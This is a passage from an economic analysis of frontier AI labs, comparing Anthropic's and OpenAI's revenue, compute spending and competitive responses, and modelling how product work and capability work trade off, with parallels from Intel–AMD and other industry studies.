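If checking is free, using both models beats using Opus alone, whatever a failure costs. Anthropic would keep the customer but sell only 35% as many runs. If checking costs more than 0.55 per task, using Opus alone is better.

Customers value capability more when failures do more damage, and they value a low price more when they can easily check the output and try again. A programmer with good automatic tests can let a cheap model fail several times, but a lawyer who has to read a whole contract to check for the model's mistakes has more reason to pay for the best one. This may be one reason why programming is not a secure market for the most expensive models, even though AI products have sold so well there.

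### Anthropic's third quarter

If customers pay for a lead, a lab that loses one should lose sales. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, then grew by about 45% in the third. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models did worse in practice than its rivals'.

Some of the slowdown in Anthropic's growth rate comes from its larger revenue base. Third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion implies about $11.7 billion in the second quarter and less than $5.9 billion in the first, so Anthropic added at least $5.8 billion in the second quarter and about $5.3 billion in the third. Its growth rate more than halved, but the amount of new revenue may have fallen by only about a tenth. OpenAI, which had supposedly gained the advantage, grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter and added about $3.3 billion.

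Raschka's figures also don't show Anthropic falling behind at the top of the market. His dates imply that Fable 5 was the first public closed model to reach 323, in early June, and that Fable 5.1 was the first to reach 337, on 1 September. Another lab could have led for part of the summer, but only with a result below 337.

Mowshowitz's explanation could still be right, because a model can do worse in practice than on tests. But then customers may have been reacting to reliability or manner as much as to general capability, and the episode would also be evidence that improving the product is valuable.

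Mowshowitz also mentions a seasonal dip as a possible explanation. That ought to have slowed OpenAI too, although its large consumer business may have different seasonal patterns. The data-retention problem should have put off few customers other than those with strict privacy rules. Usage records for individual customers could distinguish these explanations by showing whether people moved to OpenAI's Astra, moved to something cheaper or increased their use more slowly. Without those records, the quarter is weak evidence that losing a lead costs a lab much revenue.

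### When a lead pays

A rough calculation shows how much the return on a lead depends on what happens after rivals catch up. Suppose a lab spends an extra $2 billion to take the lead, and customers move to its new model at a steady rate over the first four weeks. If g is the extra profit per week once they have all moved, a lead of L weeks earns g(L − 2), because the lab averages only half of g per week during the first four weeks. The table gives the value of g at which the lab breaks even. In the last column, a quarter of the extra profit continues for a year after a rival matches the model.

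| Length of lead | If every customer leaves afterwards | If a quarter of the profit continues for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 52 days, as with Fable 5.1 and Kimi | $370 million a week | $110 million a week |
| 30 weeks, near the top of the cybersecurity estimates | $71 million a week | $49 million a week |

The $2 billion and the 25% are invented, but the scale is realistic. Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter was about $1.3 billion a week, so a 52-day lead that won no lasting customers would have to add weekly profit equal to 28% of that revenue. If 25% of the added profit continued after the lead ended, the requirement would fall to about 8%. For a lead this short, keeping some customers helps almost as much as staying ahead four times as long.

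A lead in capability is most likely to be profitable in work where mistakes are expensive and hard to detect, open models lag by most of a year, and customers tend to stay with their supplier. Long unsupervised projects for large companies may meet all of these conditions. Translation meets hardly any of them, and a lab that wants more of that market should make its models cheaper. A lab that sells to both kinds of customer has reason to do frontier work for the first and product work for the second. That changes if the lab expects its lead to speed up its own research, because the lead could then be worth having even if it loses money on sales.

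## What labs spend money on and how rivals change their priorities

The three positions imply different behavior by labs. If competition rewards frontier capability, a lab with growing sales should put much of the extra money into research and respond to a rival's success with a better model. If competition rewards cheaper and more useful products, labs should use a growing share of their computing power to serve customers and respond to rivals with features and price cuts. If each lab's direction depends on its own strengths, labs that face the same rivals should still spend differently.

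### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic took in $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945 billion on computing power and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of the computing bill went to research and development and, by estimate, less than a third went to serving customers, Downing reported. Anthropic therefore spent more than $4.4 billion on computing for research in six months. In all of 2025, it spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and about $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers, according to a breakdown Epoch AI compiled from press reports. As the first position predicts, the share spent on serving customers seems to have fallen, from about 40% to less than a third, even though Anthropic's revenue in those six months was more than three times its revenue for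 all of 2025.

R&D World puts Anthropic's total research and development expense for the half-year at $9.74 billion. Garfinkle gave roughly the same figure for research computing alone, but that cannot be right, because Anthropic's entire computing bill was smaller. The $9.74 billion must also include salaries and other costs.

The table combines figures that Parekh and Sacra's *Anthropic* took from the prospectus and its first amendment. Some computing costs are calculated from the ratios they give.

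| Quarter | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Computing cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $2.51 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.72 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 |

Anthropic's computing bill kept growing, so the last column does not necessarily mean that the company was turning away from research. Until mid-2026, revenue grew faster than the bill. In the third quarter, the bill rose by 78% and revenue by 47%, which reduced Anthropic's margin. The company attributed the drop mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing power. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that, over a longer period, Anthropic's computing costs have roughly quadrupled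 each year while OpenAI's have tripled.

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, and could have made a much larger one by cutting research. Over the first half of the year, it spent about $1.04 for every dollar of revenue. A lab might reinvest this heavily because it expects more capable frontier models to be profitable, or because it is on the upgrade treadmill described in *Up the Stack* and has to reinvest just to keep its customers. Anthropic's accounts can't show which reason applies.

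### OpenAI and two smaller labs

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but the journalist Ed Zitron reported its audited 2025 results and the Financial Times verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of about $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. It spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic spent about $2.16 that year, by Epoch AI's figures. OpenAI's revenue has since grown, reaching about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information.

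Epoch AI estimated in an analysis of GPT-5 that OpenAI's spending on research computing grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Research still fell to about half of OpenAI's computing power, because the computing used to serve customers grew even faster. Over the same period, OpenAI's rivals became more numerous and much closer in capability. The falling share could be evidence that competition pushes labs toward broader products, and the rising total could be evidence that it pushes them toward more capable models, but competition may not have caused either change. OpenAI had many more users in 2025 than in 2024, and it would have had to serve them even without rivals.

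The difference between the two companies fits the third position better. Of the computing power each company divided between research and customers in 2025, about 60% went to research at Anthropic and about half at OpenAI. ChatGPT's many free users use computing power without paying for it, while Anthropic's business customers mostly pay for what they use. But the gap is only about ten percentage points, and the Anthropic figure comes from press reports of its finances, so this is weak evidence.

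Much smaller companies devote an even larger share of their computing power to research. Epoch AI's breakdown also covers two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026.

| Company and period | Revenue | Research computing | Computing for customers | Research computing as a share of all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 42% |
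| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $142 million | $38 million | 45% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27 million | $183 million | $9 million | 59% |

Z.ai spent about twenty times as much on computing for research as on computing for customers, mostly because it had few customers. Other companies can also run its open-weight models for their own customers, and then they pay for the chips. Research can therefore take up a large share of a lab's computing budget because the lab is pursuing more capable models or because it doesn't sell much.

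### Why a large research budget is not proof of a race to the frontier

As an accounting category, research and development includes a lot of product-side improvement. When a lab trains a smaller model to copy a larger one, or tests a cheaper way of running its models, the computing counts as research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent only about $500 million of its $5 billion research computing budget for 2024 on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and other research. These figures are old and cover one company. Some of the experiments were certainly attempts to make models more capable, but nobody outside the labs knows how the remaining 90% divides between improving capability and cutting costs.

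If most of the money goes on finding out what works, as the same estimate suggests, a rival that learns the answer can build a similar model for much less. In the most extreme case, a rival of OpenAI could have skipped $4.5 billion of research and paid only for the final runs. Real savings would be smaller, since a rival has to run some experiments of its own. Labs still keep paying for discoveries that others can partly copy, so either they expect to keep enough of the benefit or they think they have no choice.

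Successful product work can even make a lab look more focused on research. Suppose a lab spends $60 million on computing for research and $40 million on computing for customers. If its engineers halve the cost of serving the same customers, research rises from 60% to 75% of its computing bill, even though research spending hasn't changed. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic, where computing for customers cost about 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025 and at most 18 cents in the first half of 2026. Different definitions may account for some of that fall, but it is too large to ignore. It is also larger than outsiders expected. PitchBook (2026), which sells data to investors, had estimated from computing data that Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter was about 44%.

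A more basic problem with inferring incentives from spending is that the accounts show how a lab uses its chips on average, while competition affects its decision about the next one. Suppose a lab has 100 chips. The first 30 it uses to serve customers earn $5 each, but any more would earn only 50 cents each, because the lab has already served nearly everybody willing to pay. A chip in research is worth $1, so the lab puts the other 70 there. A rival then launches a faster product, and the lab will lose customers unless it speeds up its own. Using ten more chips to serve customers would now save sales worth $2 per chip, so the lab moves ten out of research. Competition has pushed the lab towards its product, even though research still uses 60% of its chips.

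Chip rentals help show how a lab would use one more chip. SpaceX presumably thought the rent from Anthropic and Google was worth more than a better Grok or more customers for the current one. SpaceXAI had about 615,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, the fewest of the five labs in Epoch AI's estimates, so renting out chips fits the earlier prediction that a lab with little chance of overtaking the leader will look for something else to sell. Anthropic, by contrast, was willing to pay extra to get the $5 billion of short-term capacity at short notice. It could have wanted the chips for research or for customers it was struggling to serve, and those uses compete directly in a shortage.

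### How labs have answered one another

The effect of competition is easier to see when a lab changes course soon after a rival acts. ChatGPT may have begun this way. In late 2022, OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Sam Altman told employees to speed up a competing product, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report. Four people familiar with the matter confirmed the story to Reuters. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. Two weeks is far too short to train a frontier model, so OpenAI must have put a model it already had into a form that ordinary people could use. This was product work, prompted by a rumour before Anthropic had sold anything.

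In the long run, however, ChatGPT's success brought in the customers and money that paid for far larger training runs, at OpenAI and elsewhere. A lab can first respond to a rival with a product, even if that product sets off competition that is mostly about capability.

Coding is a less clear case. Anthropic concentrated on business customers early, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits that focus for most of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Anthropic launched Claude Code, which writes and tests software largely by itself, in February 2025. OpenAI released a similar tool in April and a cloud version in May. Parekh describes OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's company as following Anthropic into this market.

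The order of events is clearer than their cause. Anthropic's total revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was $376 million, and Claude Code existed for only part of that quarter, so Claude Code's commercial success can't explain OpenAI's April release. OpenAI may already have been building a coding tool. OpenAI's later investment is easier to attribute to Anthropic, because by then everybody could see how much businesses would pay. A coding agent is also as hard to classify as ChatGPT Work, for the same reason.

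OpenAI and Anthropic are now both combining their coding agents with tools for general office work, according to Sacra, which counts against the idea that labs stick to their strengths. OpenAI, which has a consumer business, moved towards Anthropic's customers, while Anthropic expanded into documents, slides, design and legal work. A lab that broadens its products can lose some of its existing business. Forbes reported that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling its own legal product. A lab that sells both models and finished products may be competing with the companies that buy its models, which makes moving into finished products less attractive than the commodity argument implies.

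GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows how competition can affect work on frontier models. Epoch AI estimated that its final training run used less computing power than that of GPT-4.5, the company's earlier large model. A bigger run would have taken longer, and Epoch AI thinks that strong market pressure probably led OpenAI not to wait. If so, competition made OpenAI choose the quicker of two ways to improve its best model, much as Bryan and colleagues found in Covid-19 research. But OpenAI was still investing in the frontier. Including experiments, it probably used more computing power on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to need a larger final run.

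Price also became important in 2026. Sacra describes OpenAI as cutting prices aggressively to win developers. In the week ending 18 August, OpenAI's cheap model GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Anthropic estimated that its own price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. The lower prices probably also increased usage, so the actual loss may have been smaller. OpenAI's prices may have forced Anthropic to cut its own, but a lab with falling costs might cut prices anyway to find new customers.

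Most of these responses were product launches or price changes. But the sample is biased, because product responses are much easier to find than frontier responses, so it supports the second position less than it seems to. A lab can launch a coding tool or change its prices within weeks of a rival's announcement, and reporters will connect the two. If the lab also orders a larger training run on the same day, the result will appear perhaps a year later and look like an ordinary release. The growth in research computing suggests that labs may well put more money into frontier responses than into product responses.

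### Investors and founders

Labs also compete for capital, and investors don't always want what customers want. Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each hoped to list their shares first, because each thought the first listing would influence how investors valued the other company. Anthropic filed confidentially on 1 June 2026, and OpenAI followed a week later. A successful listing pays for work on making models both better and cheaper. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered about 801 million new shares at an expected price of $70 to $78. That would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees, enough to cover more than five quarters of computing at the third-quarter rate.

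In the contest formula, extra money does not change a lab's direction, because direction depends on what frontier and product work are each worth. But a lab short of cash may have to favour whatever pays soonest. Investors can remove that pressure, and if they do, some frontier spending reflects cheap capital more than competition for customers.

Investors can also put pressure on labs. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in the spring made sense only if its revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030, with gross margins of 40% to 50%. Its annualised revenue in May was $47 billion, so revenue would have to grow roughly seven- to tenfold. A target like that gives a lab reason both to build models that can do much more valuable work and to sell today's abilities to many more companies.

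Anthropic's contracts for computing power make growth more urgent. By the autumn, it had agreed to pay about $895 billion over the coming years, including $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its customers have committed to far less. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers can leave at any time, and the company's contracted future revenue was only $13.8 billion. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, reckons that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup these commitments.

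These bills could push Anthropic towards products that keep customers from leaving, but the contracts could also increase research. If sales disappoint, Anthropic will have paid for chips that no customer needs, and using them for experiments will cost little extra. It could instead cut prices to attract more customers. If it chose experiments, research spending would rise because demand was weak, and somebody looking only at the accounts might mistake that for a new push towards the frontier.

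Many of a lab's investors are also its suppliers. Microsoft received close to half of OpenAI's spending in 2025. Google has invested in Anthropic and sells it computing power under a commitment of at least $121 billion, while competing with it through Gemini. These suppliers profit when a lab uses more computing power, whether for research or for customers. Google therefore earns something from Anthropic's frontier work even when that work produces a better model than Gemini.

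Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, through a special share that carries no right to profits. A separate trust can choose most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, the company must also weigh its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Investors who wanted less research and higher profits could therefore do little except sell their shares. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much money Anthropic would give up for safety.

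Fortune (2026) recalled that Anthropic's Dario Amodei once said "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center". Since then, the company has signed some of the largest computing contracts in the industry. Amodei may have changed course because rivals made it necessary, because demand was much stronger than expected, or because Anthropic wanted to build more powerful models all along. A company with different founders might have spent less in the same market.

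### What labs would do without rivals

To measure the effect of competition, we would need to know how the same lab would behave without it. OpenAI's history is a poor substitute. The company had few close rivals in 2023 and many by 2025, but over the same period it also gained an enormous number of users, raised far more money and learned new ways to train models. Comparing two labs at the same time has a similar weakness, because Anthropic and OpenAI have different customers and founders.

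In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that labs regularly publish how they allocate computing power, how much of their research AI systems do, and how well people oversee those systems. If several labs did this, outsiders could check whether the share of computing power spent on research rises or falls in the months after a rival releases a stronger model or a cheap open-weight model appears. The data would be more useful if labs separated work to raise capability from work to lower costs.

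Anthropic also wrote that it would expect its numbers to shift if labs coordinated to slow down frontier development, which is about as close as a lab has come to admitting that its current allocation depends on what others do. But such an agreement would probably also limit frontier research directly, so any fall in research spending would be due partly to the rules and only partly to labs no longer having to keep up with each other. How labs used the chips still available to them under the agreement might be more informative. If they moved the chips into cheaper and more useful products, that would suggest that competition had been holding such work back. If they put them into whatever capability research the rules still allowed, they probably want to be at the frontier for reasons beyond competition.

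## Whether product work and capability work can be separated

Some product work also makes a lab's best models more capable or speeds up work on the next ones. The contest formula assumes instead that every chip or researcher assigned to product work contributes nothing to the frontier, and all three positions rely on a similar assumption. If enough product work does contribute, a lab could put most of its resources into products without falling behind at the frontier.

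### What a cheaper attempt buys

Suppose a model solves a hard programming task 20% of the time, each attempt costs $1, and automatic tests show whether an attempt has worked. If engineers cut the cost to 20 cents, a customer with $1 can let the model try five times. The chance that all five attempts fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the model now solves the task 67% of the time. In general, if p is the chance of success on one attempt and k is the number of attempts, the chance of at least one success is

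1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The engineers have not changed the model, yet for the same money it performs like a much more capable one.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. In practice, a model will fail some tasks however often it tries. The table shows three ways a model could succeed on 20% of single attempts.

| How the model's successes are spread | One attempt | Five attempts |
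|---|---|---|
| A 20% chance on every task | 20% | 67% |
| A 40% chance on half the tasks, none on the rest | 20% | 46% |
| Certain success on a fifth of the tasks, none on the rest | 20% | 20% |

Real models seem to fall between the extremes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) asked 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, six times each. GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, was right 74.8% of the time on a single try. If every try at every question had that same independent chance of success, Luna would get at least one right answer in four tries on 99.6% of the questions. The actual figure was 85.4%. For GPT-6.2 Astra, four tries raised the score only from 97.8% to 97.9%.

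Cheaper inference also helps labs train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries each problem many times, so cheaper inference lets a lab run more attempts on the same budget. This kind of training works best where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

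A lab can also spend the savings on letting a model reason for longer. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score for consistently correct answers rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and symbol handling. On visual questions, that score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. So the capability gained from the same saving on inference can vary widely by field.

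Longer context helps with tasks that would otherwise exceed what a model can take in at once. One technique, compaction, condenses earlier work so that the model can keep going. In its system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI credits compaction with improving the model's work on long tasks. OpenAI also reported that turning on compaction and letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Customers can change both settings without any new training, so this is a product-side improvement, but it raises performance on the kind of task that people use to judge frontier capability.

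### What customers contribute

Revenue from customers pays for the chips that train the next model. Todd calls this a flywheel in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eight times in the part of 2026 he covered. Growth has since slowed to four or five times a year, based on third-quarter figures for Anthropic and OpenAI.

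A dollar from advertising buys as many training chips as a dollar from a coding tool. Revenue therefore gives a lab a reason to do whatever product work pays best, but it isn't evidence that any particular product contributes to capability.

Training data depends more on the particular product than revenue does. When programmers accept a model's code, undo it or run tests on it, they produce evidence of whether the model succeeded. A lab can train on that evidence only where its terms allow, and contracts with businesses often rule it out. Consumer chats may be easier to use, but they seldom show whether a long piece of professional work was right. Labs can also write practice tasks and learn from their own staff's use of the tools, so customer data probably links product work to capability work less strongly than revenue does, especially for a company that sells mainly to businesses.

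### Coding agents

Coding agents are the clearest case of overlap because labs both sell them and use them to build new models. At OpenAI, the product came first. According to the company's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), its staff still mostly used ChatGPT for work in the first few months after it publicly released its coding agent, Codex.

OpenAI's use of agents in research grew quickly in 2026. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents in the research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been shorter than the time people worked. Researchers were also each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they had much more computing power, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the agents.

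METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a set of tasks and defined a model's time horizon as the human completion time of tasks at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

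The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human task times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are nearly equal in difficulty for AI models. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

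Research also requires judgement, and models do worse at that. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also found that agents did poorly on open-ended research, but did not settle whether AI needs that ability to speed up its own development.

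OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated how often agents finished, without human help, the tasks that OpenAI's researchers had delegated to them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so part of the rise could reflect a better choice of tasks.

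Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, where much of the work of making models cheaper happens. The coding tasks may just be harder, but agents still seem to be automating parts of frontier research sooner than some of the engineering behind cheaper products.

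Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmarks give a misleading picture of work inside labs. He compared estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Those extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times longer than those from OpenAI's internal records, and 41 times longer than those from Google's. Some of the gap may come from requests that nobody could have completed, but its size is a good reason not to assume that a lab can safely hand over a 27-hour research project to a model.

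The best evidence that agents speed up frontier research as a whole is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused more than half of the acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

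Anthropic's eightfold increase in code can be consistent with a doubling in the pace of research. If coding took half of researchers' time and became eight times faster, while everything else took as long as before, research would be 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8, times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace. Readers of a later analysis by Kwa discussed the same limit, which depends on how much of the work is coding and whether researchers can shift their time to other tasks.

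OpenAI's researchers value the agents. The median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, at customer prices. In a hypothetical survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the best coding agents. Taken literally, that answer means 70 chips with agents are worth as much to that researcher as 100 without them. People are not very good at answering such questions, so this is only a rough indication of how much a product can contribute to research.

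OpenAI could get most of this benefit without selling Codex. Selling it brings in revenue and reveals faults that its own staff might miss, but it also uses chips and gives rivals the same tool. Product work and capability work overlap mainly in development, because training that makes an agent better at customers' software usually makes it better at the lab's software too, and the lab only has to do that training once.

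### Does reliability improve along with capability?

Improving reliability counts as product work, but models also need reliability to complete long tasks. If a model makes a fatal mistake on 2% of steps, it will finish a 100-step task about 13% of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent. Halving the error rate raises that to 37%. Work on reliability could therefore extend what the best models can do.

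Frontier work might also improve reliability without any separate effort. *Humanity's First Exam* is useful for testing this because it measures how consistently models answer easy questions. Each question has four versions, and a model succeeds only if it answers each version correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure.

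Newer models generally did better. OpenAI's Astra improved from 83.4% in version 6 to 92.4% in version 6.2, and Anthropic's Claude Fable improved from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2. Larger models also usually did better than smaller ones from the same company.

But capability and reliability did not always go together. Fable 5.2 led the general index that Raschka used to compare open and closed models, yet it came ninth here, almost 19 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Counting its refusals and technical failures as correct would add only 3.2 points. Fable did worst on visual questions, which explains part of the gap, but it also trailed by 15 points on mathematics and symbol handling.

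The exam probably exaggerates how unreliable models are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and more than half of the final questions involve images. On average, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, which looks more like a missing ability than inconsistency. Frontier work seems to make models more reliable in general, but labs differ enough that work aimed specifically at reliability could also matter.

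### Three kinds of product work

Much product work has little to do with capability. A model doesn't get better at proving theorems when a lab designs a clearer interface, bills in more currencies, sells advertisements, connects the model to office software or answers customers' complaints. Apart from the money it costs, such work takes resources from frontier research only if it uses chips or people that the research needs. A lab can hire a billing engineer, for example, without losing a researcher.

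Serving free users is different because it needs chips, which labs can quickly put to other uses. When OpenAI restricted research on Astra in August 2026, the computing power it allocated to such models fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers moved work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

| Effect on the frontier | Product work | Least certain placement |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds it | Cheaper inference, longer context, coding agents, reliability | Reliability, because fixes for one product may not carry over to other tasks |
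| Neutral | Interfaces, billing, customer support, office connectors | Connectors, because they may give agents practice at long office tasks |
| Draws resources away | Serving free users, advertising, small models for simple jobs | Advertising, because it needs many free users but also earns money for research |

Neutral work is not part of the contest because it uses few of the resources that labs are dividing. It can still affect the contest indirectly. For example, a better sales team could raise V, the value of a lead. The original formula applies to work that draws resources away.

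Work that feeds the frontier changes the trade-off. Let s be the fraction of each unit of product work that also counts as frontier effort, and let b be what a unit of frontier work earns by improving products. Moving one unit from products to the frontier now adds only 1 − s to a lab's frontier effort, and costs it only m − b. With N equal labs that do some of each kind of work, each lab's frontier effort from both sources is

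(1 − s) · V / (m − b) · (N − 1)/N²

The table uses two labs with 50 units each, V = 100 and m = 1. The spillover values are invented because nobody has measured them.

| Spillovers | Units assigned to the frontier | Units assigned to products | Frontier effort from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Products help the frontier (s = 0.2) | 12.5 | 37.5 | 20 |
| The frontier helps products (b = 0.2) | 31.25 | 18.75 | 31.25 |
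| Both | 18.75 | 31.25 | 25 |

In the second row, labs halve the resources they assign to the frontier, but their frontier effort falls by only a fifth. It falls because moving a unit out of products now also removes some frontier effort, which makes the move less worthwhile. If s were large enough, the formula would imply that labs do no dedicated frontier work, which is unrealistic because product work cannot replace large training runs.

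Coding agents belong in the last row because better models make better agents, which speed up research. Someone who counted only the resources assigned to the frontier would think these labs had cut their effort by a quarter, when it had not changed.

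## How rivalry shaped research in other industries

Nobody can observe how OpenAI would behave without Anthropic, but economists have estimated how Intel would have behaved without AMD, its main rival in computer processors. Others have studied rivalry in disk drives, protein research and British industry. Most of this work measures how much firms innovate, and much less of it measures which problems they work on, although that matters more for the choice between frontier capability and better products.

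### Intel without AMD

In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) studied personal computer processors from 1993 to 2004, when Intel and AMD sold 95% of them. Their data covered prices, costs, sales, research spending and chip speed on standard tests. They built a model in which the two companies set prices and research budgets while customers decide when to upgrade. After fitting the model to the real market, they ran it again without AMD.

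| Market | Research spending per quarter | Quarters in which the best chip improves by a step (about 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | $830 million | 59.9% |
| Intel alone | $1,672 million | 62.4% |
| A planner maximising total benefit | $6,672 million | 86.9% |

Without competition from AMD, chips would have improved 4.2% faster, but prices would have been 50% higher, leaving consumers $12 billion a year worse off. Intel alone would also have spent twice as much on research as the two companies together for that small gain in speed, partly because when two companies are level, a success by either one moves the frontier. Higher research spending at an AI lab could likewise produce a much smaller proportional increase in progress.

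A monopolist innovates more in this model because chips last. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases replaced an older machine, so Intel's new chips had to compete with the ones it had already sold. Without AMD, Intel could also charge more for each upgrade.

Like Intel and AMD, Anthropic and OpenAI both have products near the top of the market, but the result may not apply to them. In the economic model behind that result, two companies innovate more than one if enough first-time buyers arrive, or if customers care a lot about quality and little about price. AI revenue has been growing several-fold a year, so there may well be enough first-time buyers.

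AI customers mostly pay for access and do not own a lasting product, which may make rivalry worse for research. In the chip model, when chips lost their value faster, research fell more with two companies than with one, because customers had less time to enjoy a better chip. Open-weight models are more like old chips. A downloaded model never wears out, so a lab has to offer its owner something clearly better.

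The study measures only the rate of innovation, because companies in its model can improve quality but cannot choose which kind of quality to improve. Goettler and Gordon note that customers and chip makers later paid more attention to power consumption as mobile computing and server farms spread. This change of direction seems to have come from new uses for chips. AI customers who start running agents all day might similarly push labs towards cheaper inference, whatever rival labs do.

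### Close rivals and distant followers

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied 311 companies listed in London, across 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They treated an industry as more competitive if its companies earned less profit per pound of sales, and measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those cited by later patents. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, a pattern economists call an inverted U. They estimated that innovation peaked where profit, after allowing for the cost of capital, was about 5% of sales.

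Innovation can also affect competition, for example when a successful inventor drives out its rivals. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked at changes in competition caused by government policy, such as the privatisations under Margaret Thatcher and the European single market, and still found an inverted U.

In their explanation, the effect of competition depends on how close the rivals are. If two companies are evenly matched and compete hard on price, neither earns much, so even a small lead is valuable. More competition therefore gives both a stronger reason to innovate. But it discourages a company that has fallen behind, because catching up would earn it only a share of the profit two evenly matched companies can make, and fierce competition keeps that profit small.

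In the model, companies are either level or one step apart. Let π be the leader's profit and h the rate at which a follower catches up by copying, without doing any research. Let c be the strength of competition, which runs from ½, where level companies share the leader's profit equally, to 1, where a price war leaves them with nothing. The research effort of each level company, a, and of a follower, b, are

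a = √(h² + 2cπ) − h

b = √(h² + a² + 2π) − h − a

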